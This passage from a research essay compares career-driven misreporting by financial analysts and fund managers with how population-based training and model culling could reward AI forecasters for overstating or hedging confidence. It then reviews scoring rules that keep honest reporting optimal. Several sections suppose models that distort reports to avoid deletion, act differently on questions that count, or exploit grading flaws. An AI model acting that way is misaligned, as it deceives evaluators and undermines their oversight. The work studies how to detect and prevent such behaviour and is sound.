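In a master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, Marcelino (2015) applied the same approach to US forecasts from 1983 to 2013, covering roughly 18,500 analysts. Among equally accurate analysts, bolder ones were again more likely to lose their jobs, but the effect was smaller and weakened after 2003, when new rules on analysts' conflicts of interest took effect. Marcelino counted analysts as having lost their jobs if they submitted no forecasts to the database in the following year, so the count includes those who left by choice, moved to a firm outside the database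 or worked for a firm that stopped submitting forecasts.

### Boldness among the best and the worst

Clarke and Subramanian (2006), in *Dynamic forecasting behavior by analysts*, found that analysts who had done much better or much worse than their peers later made the boldest earnings forecasts, while those in the middle stayed closest to the consensus. In their model, an analyst's pay rises faster the better her reputation is, so a highly regarded analyst gains more from a success than she loses from an equally large failure. An analyst who is far behind has little to lose from another failure.

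The worst performers also faced the highest risk of dismissal, which seems to contradict the finding that vulnerable analysts stay near the consensus. Yet in a 2004 working paper with the same title, Subramanian and Clarke write that analysts have more incentive to herd when they are more likely to be fired. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports the same combination for mutual fund managers. Those far ahead or far behind took more risk, but other things being equal, managers took less risk when they were more likely to be fired.

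I think both can be true because a manager's record and her employer's strictness are different things. A stricter employer gives a manager with a middling record more reason to protect it, but one with a disastrous record may already expect to be fired, in which case only a gamble can help.

The best performers' boldness fits less well with the rule that agents hedge when safe and extremise when at risk. But an analyst far above any cutoff gains almost nothing by hedging, so even a small reward for standing out could outweigh that gain. She may also be better informed, since a good record predicts boldness in Clement and Tse's data too.

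### Analysts who are behind at midyear

Following the same analysts through a year reduces the effect of differences in ability. Yin and Zhang did this in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, using forecasts from 1991 to 2007. They treated analysts as competing in two annual contests, one for a place on a magazine's "All-star" list and one for a share of their brokerage house's bonuses. A forecast counted as bold if it was above both the analyst's previous forecast and the consensus, or below both.

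In 52,022 observations, each covering one analyst and one company, analysts who ranked lower at midyear were more likely to become bolder in the second half. The odds of a larger increase in boldness were about 17% lower for analysts at the top of the industry ranking than for those at the bottom, and 27% lower when analysts were ranked within their brokerage house.

Those figures compare extremes that few analysts came near. The average industry ranking was only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Yin and Zhang estimate that an analyst at that average had odds only about 3% lower than one at zero. The effect also may not come entirely from being behind. The ranking adds up an analyst's accuracy on each company, weighted by the company's share of the industry's market value, so an analyst who covers a few small companies ranks low no matter how accurate she is.

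The pattern over the year looks more like a response to a contest. When Yin and Zhang ranked analysts after one quarter, the industry ranking had almost no effect. After two quarters, moving from the bottom to the top cut the odds of a bold forecast by about 15%, and after three quarters by about 25%. An agent running out of time has a similar reason to gamble. But when Yin and Zhang used a continuous measure of boldness, the industry effect was small and the effect of the ranking within the house disappeared.

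Yin and Zhang also checked whether the added boldness came with better forecasts. Among analysts who were ahead at midyear, each unit of added boldness was associated with a gain of 0.031 on their measure of accuracy. Among those behind, the gain was only 0.012. The difference could mean that trailing analysts were worse informed, so Yin and Zhang repeated the comparison from the second half of one year to the first half of the next, when no contest was in its closing stage. The gains were almost equal, at 0.033 and 0.030.

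This is the best evidence here that incentives, and not just information, made some forecasts bolder. It doesn't show that the bolder forecasts were lies. Even among trailing analysts, accuracy didn't fall on average as boldness rose.

The effect of the rankings was significant only for less experienced analysts, the same group that Hong and colleagues found closest to the consensus. Yin and Zhang point out that the findings are compatible, because the first is about changes in analysts' boldness, not its level. A young analyst can become bolder in the autumn and still be more cautious than her older colleagues.

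### Fund managers in rising and falling markets

Fund managers can win large rewards for finishing near the top and lose their jobs for finishing near the bottom. *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking* (Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele, 2009) examines which of these incentives matters more to a manager who is behind at midyear.

They used the market's return in the first half of the year to separate the two motives. After the market rises, investors put more money into funds, so a manager who finishes near the top can expect a larger fund and higher pay. After it falls, funds attract less new money, more of them close and new jobs are harder to find. A manager who is behind at midyear should therefore take more risk if the market has risen and less if it has fallen.

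The 2008 version by Kempf and colleagues covers US share funds from 1980 to 2003, with 18,924 observations, each of one fund in one year. To measure the risk that managers intended to take, they combined each fund's holdings in the second half of the year with the volatility of those shares in the first half, so that an unexpected rise in a share's volatility wouldn't count as a manager's decision to take more risk. The table shows how much more the best-ranked managers increased their risk than the worst-ranked ones. The funds' average risk was 0.152.

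| Market in the first half of the year | Years | Best-ranked minus worst-ranked | As a share of average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 17 | −0.009 | −6% |
| Falling | 7 | +0.016 | +11% |
| All years together | 24 | about 0 | about 0 |

The two effects cancel, so a study that did not account for the state of the market would have found neither. Of the 24 year-by-year estimates, 17 were significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction.

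The state of the market is only a stand-in for the risk of dismissal, and it also affects which funds fall behind. Funds that held riskier shares tend to trail in a falling market, and cautious funds tend to trail in a rising one. If every fund drifted back towards a typical level of risk, trailing funds would therefore cut their risk in falling markets and raise it in rising ones, even if no manager worried about being fired. Kempf and colleagues did find such a drift, but their estimates hardly changed, at −0.007 and 0.015, when they controlled for each fund's earlier risk and other characteristics.

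Managers with long careers responded about half as strongly as their younger colleagues to the chance of higher pay, but the two groups behaved much alike in falling markets.

### Why endangered people often play safe

Trailing managers who cut risk when dismissal is likely can still fit the rule that endangered agents gamble, because most of them may be on the safe side of the cutoff. In this study, "trailing" means only being in the bottom half at midyear. If an employer fires the worst tenth, most of these managers will keep their jobs as long as nothing else goes wrong. Trying to keep a job usually favours caution because most people succeed, while trying for a place on an All-star list favours risk because few do.

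Kempf and colleagues note that managers with extremely bad results might gamble to save their jobs, but that a catastrophic year could stop them from ever finding another job in the industry.

Analysts also seem to respond to the state of their industry. Yin and Zhang found that midyear rankings affected how boldly analysts forecast in years of high market activity, when pay differences were larger, but had no significant effect in quieter years. *Sell-side analysts' career concerns during banking stresses* (Nolte, Nolte and Vasios, 2014) found that analysts stayed closer to the consensus when there was bad news about banks, which employ them.

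Fear of losing a job could explain this, but bad times also make forecasting harder. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, found that economic forecasters in most industrial countries exaggerated their differences, but that forecasters tended to herd when uncertainty was high. An honest forecaster who trusts her own information less in a crisis would also move towards the consensus. Nolte and colleagues controlled for conditions across the economy, so the difficulty of forecasting in bad times is less likely to explain their whole result.

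### Looking for exaggeration in the errors

The distance between forecasts and the consensus doesn't show whether they are too close to it or too far from it, but forecast errors can. Suppose an analyst forecasts $1.10 when the consensus is $1.00. If she thinks earnings are equally likely to land above or below $1.10, and she is right, earnings should fall below forecasts like hers about half the time. If they fall below much more often than that, the forecasts are too far from the consensus, and if they usually come in higher, the forecasts are too close to it.

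Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, developed a test of this kind that allows for industry-wide shocks. An unexpected slump makes forecasts above the consensus look exaggerated and those below it look too timid, so the two errors roughly cancel when both groups count equally. They found that analysts overshot the consensus in the direction of their own information, the opposite of herding.

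Other methods give different answers. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses mergers between brokerage houses, which can reduce the number of analysts following a company. In its model, when there are fewer forecasters, their forecasts spread out if each wants to be near the others and move closer together if each wants to be different. It finds strong evidence of herding. Cohn and Juergens (2014), in *How Much Do Analysts Influence Each Other's Forecasts?*, estimated that when one analyst's new forecast is a cent above another's latest one, the second analyst raises hers by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. But they found no support for the idea that career concerns cause herding or its opposite. Analysts may follow each other because they learn from each other.

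*Assessing the Evidence of Macro-Forecaster Herding* (2014) shows how such tests can mislead. Several tests gave conflicting results when applied to forecasts of inflation and economic growth. Individual quirks or reporting errors could explain these results without any imitation. For instance, a typing error that moves a forecast away from the consensus looks like deliberate exaggeration.

Even a perfect test of errors could not show whether an analyst was dishonest, because it compares her report with the best forecast she could have made from her information, not with what she believed. An analyst who sincerely overrates her own research makes the same errors as one who exaggerates to get noticed. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know what the analyst believed, or to change her incentives without changing her information. Yin and Zhang's comparison across the end of the year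 comes closest to this.

### Applying the evidence to trained systems

That experiment is much easier to run on a trained system. An evaluator can make two identical copies, give them the same question and evidence, and tell only one that it will be replaced if it scores below a cutoff. If their reports differ consistently over many questions, the stated cutoff caused the difference. The comparison works only if the system responds to what it is told about its incentives. It would miss a habit of exaggerating learned in training, because both copies would have it.

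Most of the human evidence concerns people who adjust to consequences they can foresee, and little of it concerns habits formed by selection. Experienced analysts make bolder forecasts than beginners. If brokerage houses dismissed bold beginners and nobody changed their behaviour, experienced analysts would instead stay closer to the consensus, because the cautious beginners would be the ones who kept their jobs. The extra knowledge and security of experienced analysts must therefore outweigh whatever effect the dismissals have on who remains.

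The incentive to choose a steadier or more variable score should carry over to any system that can estimate its position and acts to avoid being removed. People's restraint may not carry over, because it comes partly from other pressures: an analyst has a reputation to protect, and her employer may dislike an unusual forecast even if it is accurate. A model that an automatic rule deletes for a low score loses no more by missing the cutoff badly than by missing it narrowly, so a trailing model that took the rule into account would have more reason to gamble than a trailing fund manager.

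## Culling in populations of learning agents

A rule that automatically deletes low-scoring models usually also replaces them. Population-based training (PBT) replaces them with copies of the best-scoring learners. A reporting habit can therefore spread by helping learners avoid deletion, as hedging does, or by helping them get copied, as extremising does.

### One round of population-based training

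Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced PBT at DeepMind as a way to tune hyperparameters. These are settings, such as the size of each training step, that ordinary training leaves alone. One round goes like this:

1. Each learner trains by itself for a while.
2. The system scores each learner. In the game-playing experiments, the score was the average reward over a learner's last 10 episodes.
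3. A learner in the bottom 20% discards its own network and copies the parameters and hyperparameters of a random learner from the top 20%.
4. The system multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and training resumes.

At the end, PBT returns only the learner with the highest score.

Jaderberg and colleagues compared population-based training (PBT) of 10 to 80 game-playing agents with training the same number of agents separately on random hyperparameters. PBT raised the best agent's average from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of 3D tasks, and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. They attribute some of the gain to luck, since agents that happened to explore well spread quickly through the population. Copying those agents helps because the copies can use what the originals found, such as a route through a maze. But if a forecaster scores well because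 its overconfident reports happened to come true, its copies will be overconfident too, with no reason to expect the same luck.

They also tried a stricter version of step 3, in which a learner compares itself with one random peer and copies it only if the peer's average is higher by a statistically significant amount. This should make learners less likely to copy a peer that was merely lucky.

The score used for selection can differ from the reward used for training. In *IMPALA*, Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) ran PBT with 24 agents that each learned 30 tasks. They ranked agents by their average score relative to a human's, capping each task at 100%. An agent that scores 100% on two tasks then beats one that scores 180% and 60%, although the second has the higher raw average. The training rewards, by contrast, limited losses more than gains. A loss could subtract at most 0.3 points,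 while a gain could add up to 5. An agent trained on these rewards benefits from taking an even bet if its chance of winning is above about 6%. The best agent scored 49.4% with PBT and 46.5% without it.

### Language models that copy each other

*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. Eight learners start from the same model, either Qwen3.5-4B or Qwen3.5-9B, and five begin with altered hyperparameters. Each learner trains on its own four processors for 66 hours, or 90 for one benchmark, and regularly takes a validation test.

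After each test, a learner compares its score with what its peers achieved after the same amount of computing time. It continues unchanged unless it is in the bottom quarter. A learner in the bottom quarter that trails the best peer by a moderate amount keeps its network and changes some hyperparameters. If it trails by more than both 5% of the best score and the standard deviation of the peers' scores, it copies another learner's network. It picks this donor at random from the current top 30% and up to ten earlier checkpoints (saved copies of a learner) that scored at least as well as the current best. It then mixes its own hyperparameters with the donor's and alters some of them.

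The alternative was to train eight learners separately with the same computing budget. These are the average percentages of test tasks completed correctly late in training:

| Test | Separate learners | Population |
|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (puzzles), well-tuned start | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Enigmata, poorly tuned start | 40.9 | 76.4 |
| Nemotron (mathematics, science, programming), smaller model | 49.3 | 60.6 |
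| Nemotron, larger model | 55.0 | 63.8 |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks done by writing code), normal | 77.0 | 84.7 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 |

The population also did better on Gaia2, a set of personal-assistant tasks. Much of the benefit came from rescuing weak learners. On Enigmata with a well-tuned start, the learner with the best validation average in the population got 78.1% right on the test, and the one with the best validation average among the separate learners got 78.0%. On the AppWorld challenge tasks, the learner chosen this way from the population scored 64.2%, below the 68.4% for the one chosen from the separate learners.

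None of these scores depends on stated confidence, so the results don't measure calibration. But the population could change the sampling temperature, which affects how a model answers its tests. A lower temperature makes a model choose its most likely words more consistently. In the run with a poorly tuned start, the median temperature fell from 0.1 to 0.057, close to the lowest value allowed. Chance could explain one such drop, and fixing the temperature made little difference on Nemotron, where the population still averaged 58.6%. If the score depended on confidence, a setting that made the stated probabilities more or less extreme could evolve in the same way.

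### Copying the best and removing the worst

Suppose a system ranks a large population of forecasters, nearly all honest, by total Brier loss. Each forecaster correctly believes 80% on each of 25 questions drawn separately for it. By the mean and variance formulas for a fixed cutoff, an honest forecaster's total has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.2. If totals are roughly normal, a forecaster needs a total below about 2.99 to reach the top fifth, and a total above about 5.01 puts it in the bottom fifth.

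Those totals are equivalent to losses of 0.12 and 0.20 per question. Reporting about 86% gives the best chance of beating the first, and reporting about 72% gives the best chance of staying within the second.

| Report | Reaches the top fifth | Falls in the bottom fifth | Expected number of copies after one round of PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 9% | 17% | 0.92 |
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |
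| 86% | 22% | 26% | 0.96 |

If the system copies the top fifth but removes agents at random, only the first column of percentages matters, so the 86% habit spreads. While still rare, it grows by about 2% a round and doubles in about 31 rounds. If the system instead removes the bottom fifth and replaces them with copies of random survivors, only the second column matters. The 72% habit then grows by about 4% a round and doubles in about 17 rounds.

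Population-based training (PBT) replaces the bottom fifth of agents with copies of the top fifth. A wider spread of scores makes an agent more likely to land in either group, and under a normal distribution these two effects cancel. Misreporting still lowers the agent's average score, so honest reporting does best.

Xu and colleagues use slightly unequal shares, with two of eight learners at risk of replacement and three eligible as donors. Applied to the forecasters, those shares alone would favour reports one or two percentage points too low. The donor pool also includes earlier checkpoints, which push reports upward because a single lucky test can put a checkpoint in the pool.

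### Where the drift stops

As a habit spreads, it changes the score that an agent needs. Suppose the system copies only the best and nearly everyone now reports r. Let h be the share of events that happened for the agent that only just makes the top fifth. Its average loss is (r − h)² + h(1 − h), which is the cutoff everyone faces. The best report for a given cutoff is the one where r(1 − r) equals the allowed average loss, so the population stops drifting when

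r(1 − r) = (r − h)² + h(1 − h)

This simplifies to (r − h)(2r − 1) = 0, so for reports above 50% the solution is r = h. The population ends up reporting the fraction of events that happened for an agent just lucky enough to be copied. For 25 events that each have an 80% chance of happening, that fraction is about 87%. If the system removes only the worst agents, the same argument gives about 73%.

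With more questions, h varies less by chance, so this distortion shrinks, unlike the distortion under a fixed cutoff. The gap from the true 80% is about 7 percentage points with 25 questions, 3 with 100 and under 2 with 400.

Selection doesn't need sharp cutoffs to favour variable scores. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) model a form of PBT in which the chance of copying a learner is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. When scores vary for a given set of hyperparameters, the set's effective score is

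ln(average of e^score)

A set that always scores 1 has an effective score of 1. A set that scores 0 or 2 with equal probability also averages 1, but its effective score is 1.43.

If the score is minus the total Brier loss, the best report r for a belief p under this rule satisfies

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × e^(2r − 1)

This is the same as the condition for avoiding ruin, except that the exponent has the opposite sign and R is 1. An agent that believes 80% does best by reporting about 90%. Rescaling the score changes how strongly this kind of copying rewards luck. If the system uses the average loss over 25 questions instead of the total, the exponent is 25 times smaller and the best report is 80.4%.

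In Borghi and colleagues' basic model, every learner is equally likely to be replaced. They also describe a version that replaces low scorers more often, by applying the same exponential weighting to the negative of the score. If scores are normally distributed, this weighting cancels the advantage of a wider spread, as happens when PBT copies and removes equal shares.

### Shared questions, skewed scores and small numbers

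Game-playing agents each play their own episodes, but forecasters in a population would more likely share one set of test questions. Honest agents with the same belief then all get the same score. Suppose every agent believes each event has an 80% chance, and all but one report 80%. If the remaining agent reports 81% on 25 questions, it beats all the others when at least 21 events happen and loses to them all otherwise. Its chance of winning is 42%. If it reports 79% instead, its chance is 38%.

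Copying only the best agent favours any report that differs from the other agents' reports, in either direction, because an honest agent has only its usual one-in-five chance of being copied. Removing only the worst agent favours matching the others, whether or not they are right. When the system copies the best and removes the worst equally often, a differing report still fails to spread through an honest population, because an agent that makes it ranks last more often than first.

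Rare misses also skew the losses, giving them a longer tail on the bad side, so more agents have losses near the cutoff for the top fifth than near the cutoff for the bottom fifth. A slightly wider spread therefore raises an agent's chance of landing in the top fifth more than its chance of landing in the bottom fifth, and the best report under equal shares rises slightly, to just under 81%.

Counting misses exactly has a larger effect. With 25 questions, many honest agents tie on the borderline, and the system chooses among them at random. A report of 79% wins every tie at the bottom and cuts the chance of removal from 20% to 11%. A report of 81% wins every tie at the top and raises the chance of being copied from 20% to 23%, while the chance of removal rises only to 22%. A small overstatement therefore has a slight advantage even when the system removes and copies equal shares of agents.

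In a small population, chance can easily outweigh these effects. If eight learners start with eight different reporting habits, repeated copying will eventually leave only one, even if none has an advantage. Geneticists' rule of thumb is that chance dominates when an advantage per generation is well below 1 divided by the population size. For the 2% advantage above, chance would dominate in populations much smaller than about 50. A habit can also spread because the learner that carries it happens to be good at something else.

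### When selection undoes what training teaches

PBT can bring out behaviour that the training inside each learner discourages. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* tests this with a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Whatever that move was, defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The training inside each learner counts only the immediate reward, so it should teach the agent to defect.

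The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. Without PBT, agents almost always learned to defect. With PBT, they often cooperated, especially in large populations with frequent selection. A large population is more likely to contain a rare cooperator with an unusually good score, which PBT then copies. Agents cooperated even when PBT selected after every move. According to the paper, this is because an agent that is cooperating now was probably also cooperating one move earlier, so cooperators tend to have higher scores.

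In the second test, the learner had to predict two random quantities that both averaged zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other at the next step, which made later losses smaller. With ordinary training, the learner learned to predict zero, while PBT with a large population often favoured predictions above 0.5.

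In a more realistic experiment, twenty learners in a simulated news recommender predicted which articles users would click, and showing an article made users more interested in its topic. Population-based training (PBT) improved accuracy sooner, but it also shifted users' interests faster and further. The extra shift occurred only with learners whose accuracy was above 60%, so weaker learners apparently couldn't exploit their influence on users.

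The proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner sacrifices reward now for a benefit later, another learner collects the benefit. Swapping brought cooperation close to its level without PBT, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one setting with 10 learners and selection after every move. The remedy didn't work in the recommender, perhaps because the copies of the environment diverged and required different predictions.

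The same conflict could arise with forecasts. Training on the Brier loss pulls each learner's reports towards its beliefs, while copying only the best scorers favours exaggeration. Training probably has the stronger effect in most cases, because a learner may take thousands of training steps between rounds of selection, and selection favours exaggerators only slightly. A distortion that comes from a hyperparameter, such as how tightly the system clips rewards, would last longer because training doesn't change hyperparameters. Context swapping wouldn't help, because an exaggerating forecaster gets its advantage on the questions it is scored on, not from a later benefit that another learner could collect.

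### Discarding checkpoints and retiring models

A developer who saves 20 checkpoints and keeps the one with the best score selects roughly the top 5%. If each checkpoint were scored on its own 25 questions, an honest one would have a 5% chance of being kept, and one that reports 91% would have about an 8% chance. Discarding only the worst of the 20 has the opposite effect. An honest checkpoint would have a 5% chance of being discarded, and one that reports 61% would have about a 1% chance.

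In practice the checkpoints usually share a validation set, which makes the error less predictable. Suppose the checkpoints report a range of probabilities around 80% for events whose true probability is 80%. The developer keeps the checkpoint whose probability is closest to the share of events that happened, and over 25 questions that share is typically off by about 8 percentage points in either direction. The developer may therefore keep an overconfident or underconfident checkpoint, and either will look well calibrated on the questions used to choose it.

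A small validation set can mislead in other ways. Xu and colleagues had only 55 validation tasks for AppWorld. In their population, the learner with the worst validation average completed 67.2% of the challenge tasks, while the learner with the best average completed 64.2%. A developer who kept only the validation winner would have discarded a learner that did better on those tasks.

Choosing once among finished checkpoints can only select from the reporting habits they already have. The effect builds up if the developer continues training from the chosen checkpoint and then chooses again, as in population-based training (PBT). When a developer retires a whole model, however, its replacement may not inherit its parameters. If the developer trains the replacement from scratch, a reporting habit can carry over only through something the two models share, such as the training recipe or text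 that the old model wrote.

### A model that knows the rule

Selection without foresight favours habits that leave more copies, while a model that knows the rule might act only to avoid removal. When PBT removes and copies equal shares of the population, the best report differs between these two cases. Reporting 72% lowers a model's chance of removal from 20% to 17%, so a model acting only to survive the next round should hedge. But it also lowers the chance of being copied from 20% to 9%. If models inherit the habit of hedging without understanding it, the habit would become about half as common in ten rounds.

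A model with foresight can also adjust its reports according to its current standing, and report honestly when nothing depends on the score. An evaluator could find an inherited habit by using questions that don't count towards selection, because the habit applies to every question that triggers it. This test could miss a model that recognizes which questions count. Models in training can learn to exploit flaws in their grading, and Xu and colleagues had to repair automatic checkers that accepted invalid answers.

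### Testing calibration under selection

No published experiment appears to have selected forecasting models by a scoring rule over many rounds and measured how their calibration changed. The closest experiment is in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026), where language models played Contexto, a game in which the player looks for a hidden word and learns how close in meaning each guess is. The models produced sets of guesses, and an evolutionary search kept the five best sets as the starting point for the next round. With each new set, the model stated the probability that its first guess would rank among the 100 closest words.

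The models were badly overconfident:

| Model | Average stated probability | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% |

Selection did not improve the accuracy of stated confidence or make it noticeably worse. Over 1,214 rounds of selection, the confidence stated for surviving guesses was no more accurate than for discarded ones. Across 1,018 pairs of parent and offspring, the accuracy of a parent's stated confidence didn't predict that of its offspring. As a check, Pan and colleagues also selected survivors at random. The search became much worse, finding one word in only one game in five, when normal selection had found it every time. They again found no sign that selection favoured accurate confidence.

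This is weak evidence about PBT. The search ranked guesses by closeness to the hidden word, so stated confidence did not affect which guesses survived. Selection also acted on the guesses and never changed the model that wrote them, so a habit of overconfidence could not be passed on through changes to its parameters. Pan and colleagues warn that rewarding accurate confidence would make it a target, and the reports would then no longer be independent evidence about the model.

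To test this directly, an experimenter could start with a population of forecasters that believe 80% and report it with small random variations. With other training switched off, the experimenter would give each forecaster 25 separate questions per round and rank the forecasters by Brier loss. If the calculations above are right, copying only the best should move the average report towards 87%, and removing only the worst should move it towards 73%. Doing both in equal shares should leave it close to 80%.

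## Selection rules that keep honest reporting optimal

An evaluator can remove the incentive to misreport by making an agent's chance of keeping its place a proper score. Suppose a firm scores an agent on 25 questions, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the agent if its average Brier loss is below that number. An average loss of 0.16 then gives an 84% chance of staying, and each reduction of 0.01 adds one percentage point, whether the agent is doing well or badly. The agent therefore does best by minimizing its expected loss, which means reporting its beliefs. This holds whatever its attitude to risk, because the only two outcomes are staying and being removed.

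However, the random cutoff separates good agents from bad ones poorly. With a fixed cutoff of 0.20, an honest agent that correctly believes 80% on every question survives 78% of the time, while an agent that knows nothing and always reports 50% never survives. With the random cutoff, the first agent survives 84% of the time and the second 75%.

Drawing the number from 0 to 0.4 instead would change them to 60% and 37.5%. This caps the penalty for average loss at 0.4, but the informed agent's average loss over 25 questions almost never reaches the cap, so its incentives hardly change. On a single question, the same cap would make 0% or 100% the best report whatever the agent believed.

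### Paying in lottery tickets

Economists developed this idea to pay people in experiments. Roth and Malouf suggested in 1979 paying subjects in lottery tickets instead of money, so that a risk-averse person would act as if risk didn't matter. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) made this a general method for eliciting beliefs. The agent wins a fixed prize if its loss is below a random number, and a smaller prize otherwise.

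An earlier version of the paper, Hossain and Okui's *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), notes that Allen proposed an equivalent rule for probabilities in 1987. Their rule also works for means, medians and other quantities. Its main proof requires the random number's range to cover every possible loss, because a smaller range would cap the penalty.

In Hossain and Okui's experiment, people reported known probabilities more accurately under this rule than when the Brier loss set their pay directly. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (*Replication*, 2020) got the same result with a slightly different design.

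A rule can do better than direct payment and still not make people honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told participants the probability that a computer had picked a red urn and asked them to report it for a chance to win $8. Participants who saw how each report would affect their chances of winning often gave a number closer to 50% than the one they had just read. Those who saw no figures about the incentives made fewer false reports, with no systematic bias. In the 2020 version of their study, *Belief Elicitation*, more than 40% of reports were false when the incentives were transparent, and only 15% of participants consistently told the truth.

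The incentive to report honestly is weak and easy to misjudge. A participant told that the urn has an 80% chance of being red has an 84% chance of winning by reporting 80%, and an 83% chance by reporting 70%. The lower report looks safer because it raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue, and lowers it only from 96% to 91% if the urn is red. Giving participants a calculator that combined the two chances removed the bias towards 50%, although false reports remained common. When Danz and colleagues dropped the question about beliefs and offered only the pairs of chances, most people didn't choose the best pair.

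An agent that reasons about the rule, such as a language model that reads a description of it, has to combine the two chances itself and could make the same mistake as people. A learner that adjusts its reports according to how often it wins doesn't have to combine them.

### The event lottery

A contest with one prize needs chances of winning that add up to 1. The Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism (ELF), designed by Witkowski and colleagues, achieves this by comparing each forecaster with the others. Let S be 1 minus the Brier loss. With n forecasters and one event, a forecaster wins with probability

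1/n + (1/n) × (own S − average S of the others)

The comparisons cancel when added up over all forecasters, so the chances total 1. No chance can be negative, because every S lies between 0 and 1. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, and the formula only subtracts them, so the best report is the one that maximizes the forecaster's own expected S.

Take the two forecasters who believe 80% and 90%. If the second reports honestly, the first has these chances of winning:

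| First forecaster's report | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Expected, given a belief of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 100% | 50.5% | 40.5% | 48.5% |

Under ELF, claiming certainty costs her two percentage points, whereas it gains her 60 when the highest score wins.

But the lottery favours the better forecaster only slightly. If the true probability is 80%, a forecaster who reports exactly that beats one who is ten percentage points off only 50.5% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, any rule that treats forecasters alike, varies smoothly with their reports and in some cases picks the better one more often than ELF must either reward misreporting or sometimes favour the worse forecaster.

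Larger contests separate forecasters even less. Nobody can have more than a 2/n chance of winning a contest of n forecasters, so among 100, one who is always certain and always right wins at most 2% of the time. The incentive to be honest shrinks too. A misreport of ten percentage points lowers the chance of winning by 0.5 percentage points in a contest of two and 0.01 in a contest of 100.

ELF also needs a bounded scoring rule, which excludes the ordinary log score. An evaluator could still use the log score by clipping reports and rescaling the scores to fit between 0 and 1.

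### One lottery for each question

With many questions, the evaluator can pick one at random and run ELF on it. This keeps reports honest even if the questions are closely connected, but the 2/n ceiling remains no matter how many questions there are.

A second version by Witkowski and colleagues, called I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. A better report on any question raises the chance of winning that lottery, and so the chance of winning the prize. More accurate forecasters win more lotteries on average, so the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100% as the number of independent questions grows. Ranking everyone by lotteries won also keeps reports honest, as long as each forecaster prefers a higher rank.

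Because of the extra randomness, this method needs more questions to identify the better forecaster. Suppose one forecaster correctly reports 90% on every question and a rival reports 50%. The informed forecaster wins each lottery 58% of the time, so it wins a 25-question contest about 79% of the time. It would need about 200 questions to win 99% of the time. If both forecasters were honest, picking the higher total score would choose the informed one 99.8% of the time after 25 questions.

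The gap is wider when forecasters are closely matched. If every event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always reports 80% while another always reports 90%, comparing total scores takes about 170 questions to pick the better forecaster 95% of the time, and using lotteries takes about 27,000.

I-ELF also depends on what Witkowski and colleagues call belief independence. Learning how one question turned out, or what rivals reported on it, must not change a forecaster's beliefs about the other questions or rivals' reports on them. Suppose 25 questions will all have the same answer. A forecaster believes "yes" has an 80% chance, and the only rival reports 50% on every question. Honest reports win the contest about 69% of the time, but reporting 100% on every question wins about 72% of the time. Because the answers are all the same, holding 25 lotteries no longer averages out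 luck in how the questions turn out, and the forecaster is again betting on a single outcome.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, show that the number of questions I-ELF needs for n forecasters grows roughly in proportion to n log n. In their example, one forecaster is always certain and right, and the other n − 1 are always certain and wrong. The good forecaster wins each lottery with probability 2/n, and each bad one wins with probability just under 1/n. With too few questions, at least one of the many bad forecasters will probably win more lotteries than the good one by luck.

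Frongillo and colleagues use a selection rule that allows slightly dishonest reports. It picks each forecaster with probability proportional to e^(ηS), where S is the forecaster's total score and η is a small number that the evaluator sets. Copying learners in proportion to e^S is the same rule with η = 1, and it rewards exaggeration. When η is small, e^(ηS) is close to the straight line 1 + ηS, so the chance of winning is almost a proper score. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for η below 0.25, it never makes sense to report a probability more than 4η from one's belief.

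The table shows how many questions are enough, according to the formulas, for a 95% chance of picking a forecaster whose expected Brier loss is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's. The exponential rule uses η = 0.0025, which keeps reports within one percentage point of beliefs.

| Forecasters | Highest score, if everyone is honest | Exponential rule | One lottery per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 120,000 | 30,000 |
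| 100 | 1,520 | 166,000 | 444,000 |
| 10,000 | 2,440 | 258,000 | 68 million |

These are worst-case guarantees, and much smaller numbers may be enough in practice. The exponential rule's requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters, as does the requirement for selecting the highest scorer. But the exponential rule's constant is large, so the lotteries have the better guarantee for ten forecasters.

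### Giving forecasters weights instead of removing them

A lottery is necessary when only one forecaster can win. If the evaluator can divide the reward, as with influence over a combined forecast, each forecaster can receive a share. Many learning algorithms do this by giving every forecaster a weight, following each one's advice in proportion to its weight, and adjusting the weights after every question.

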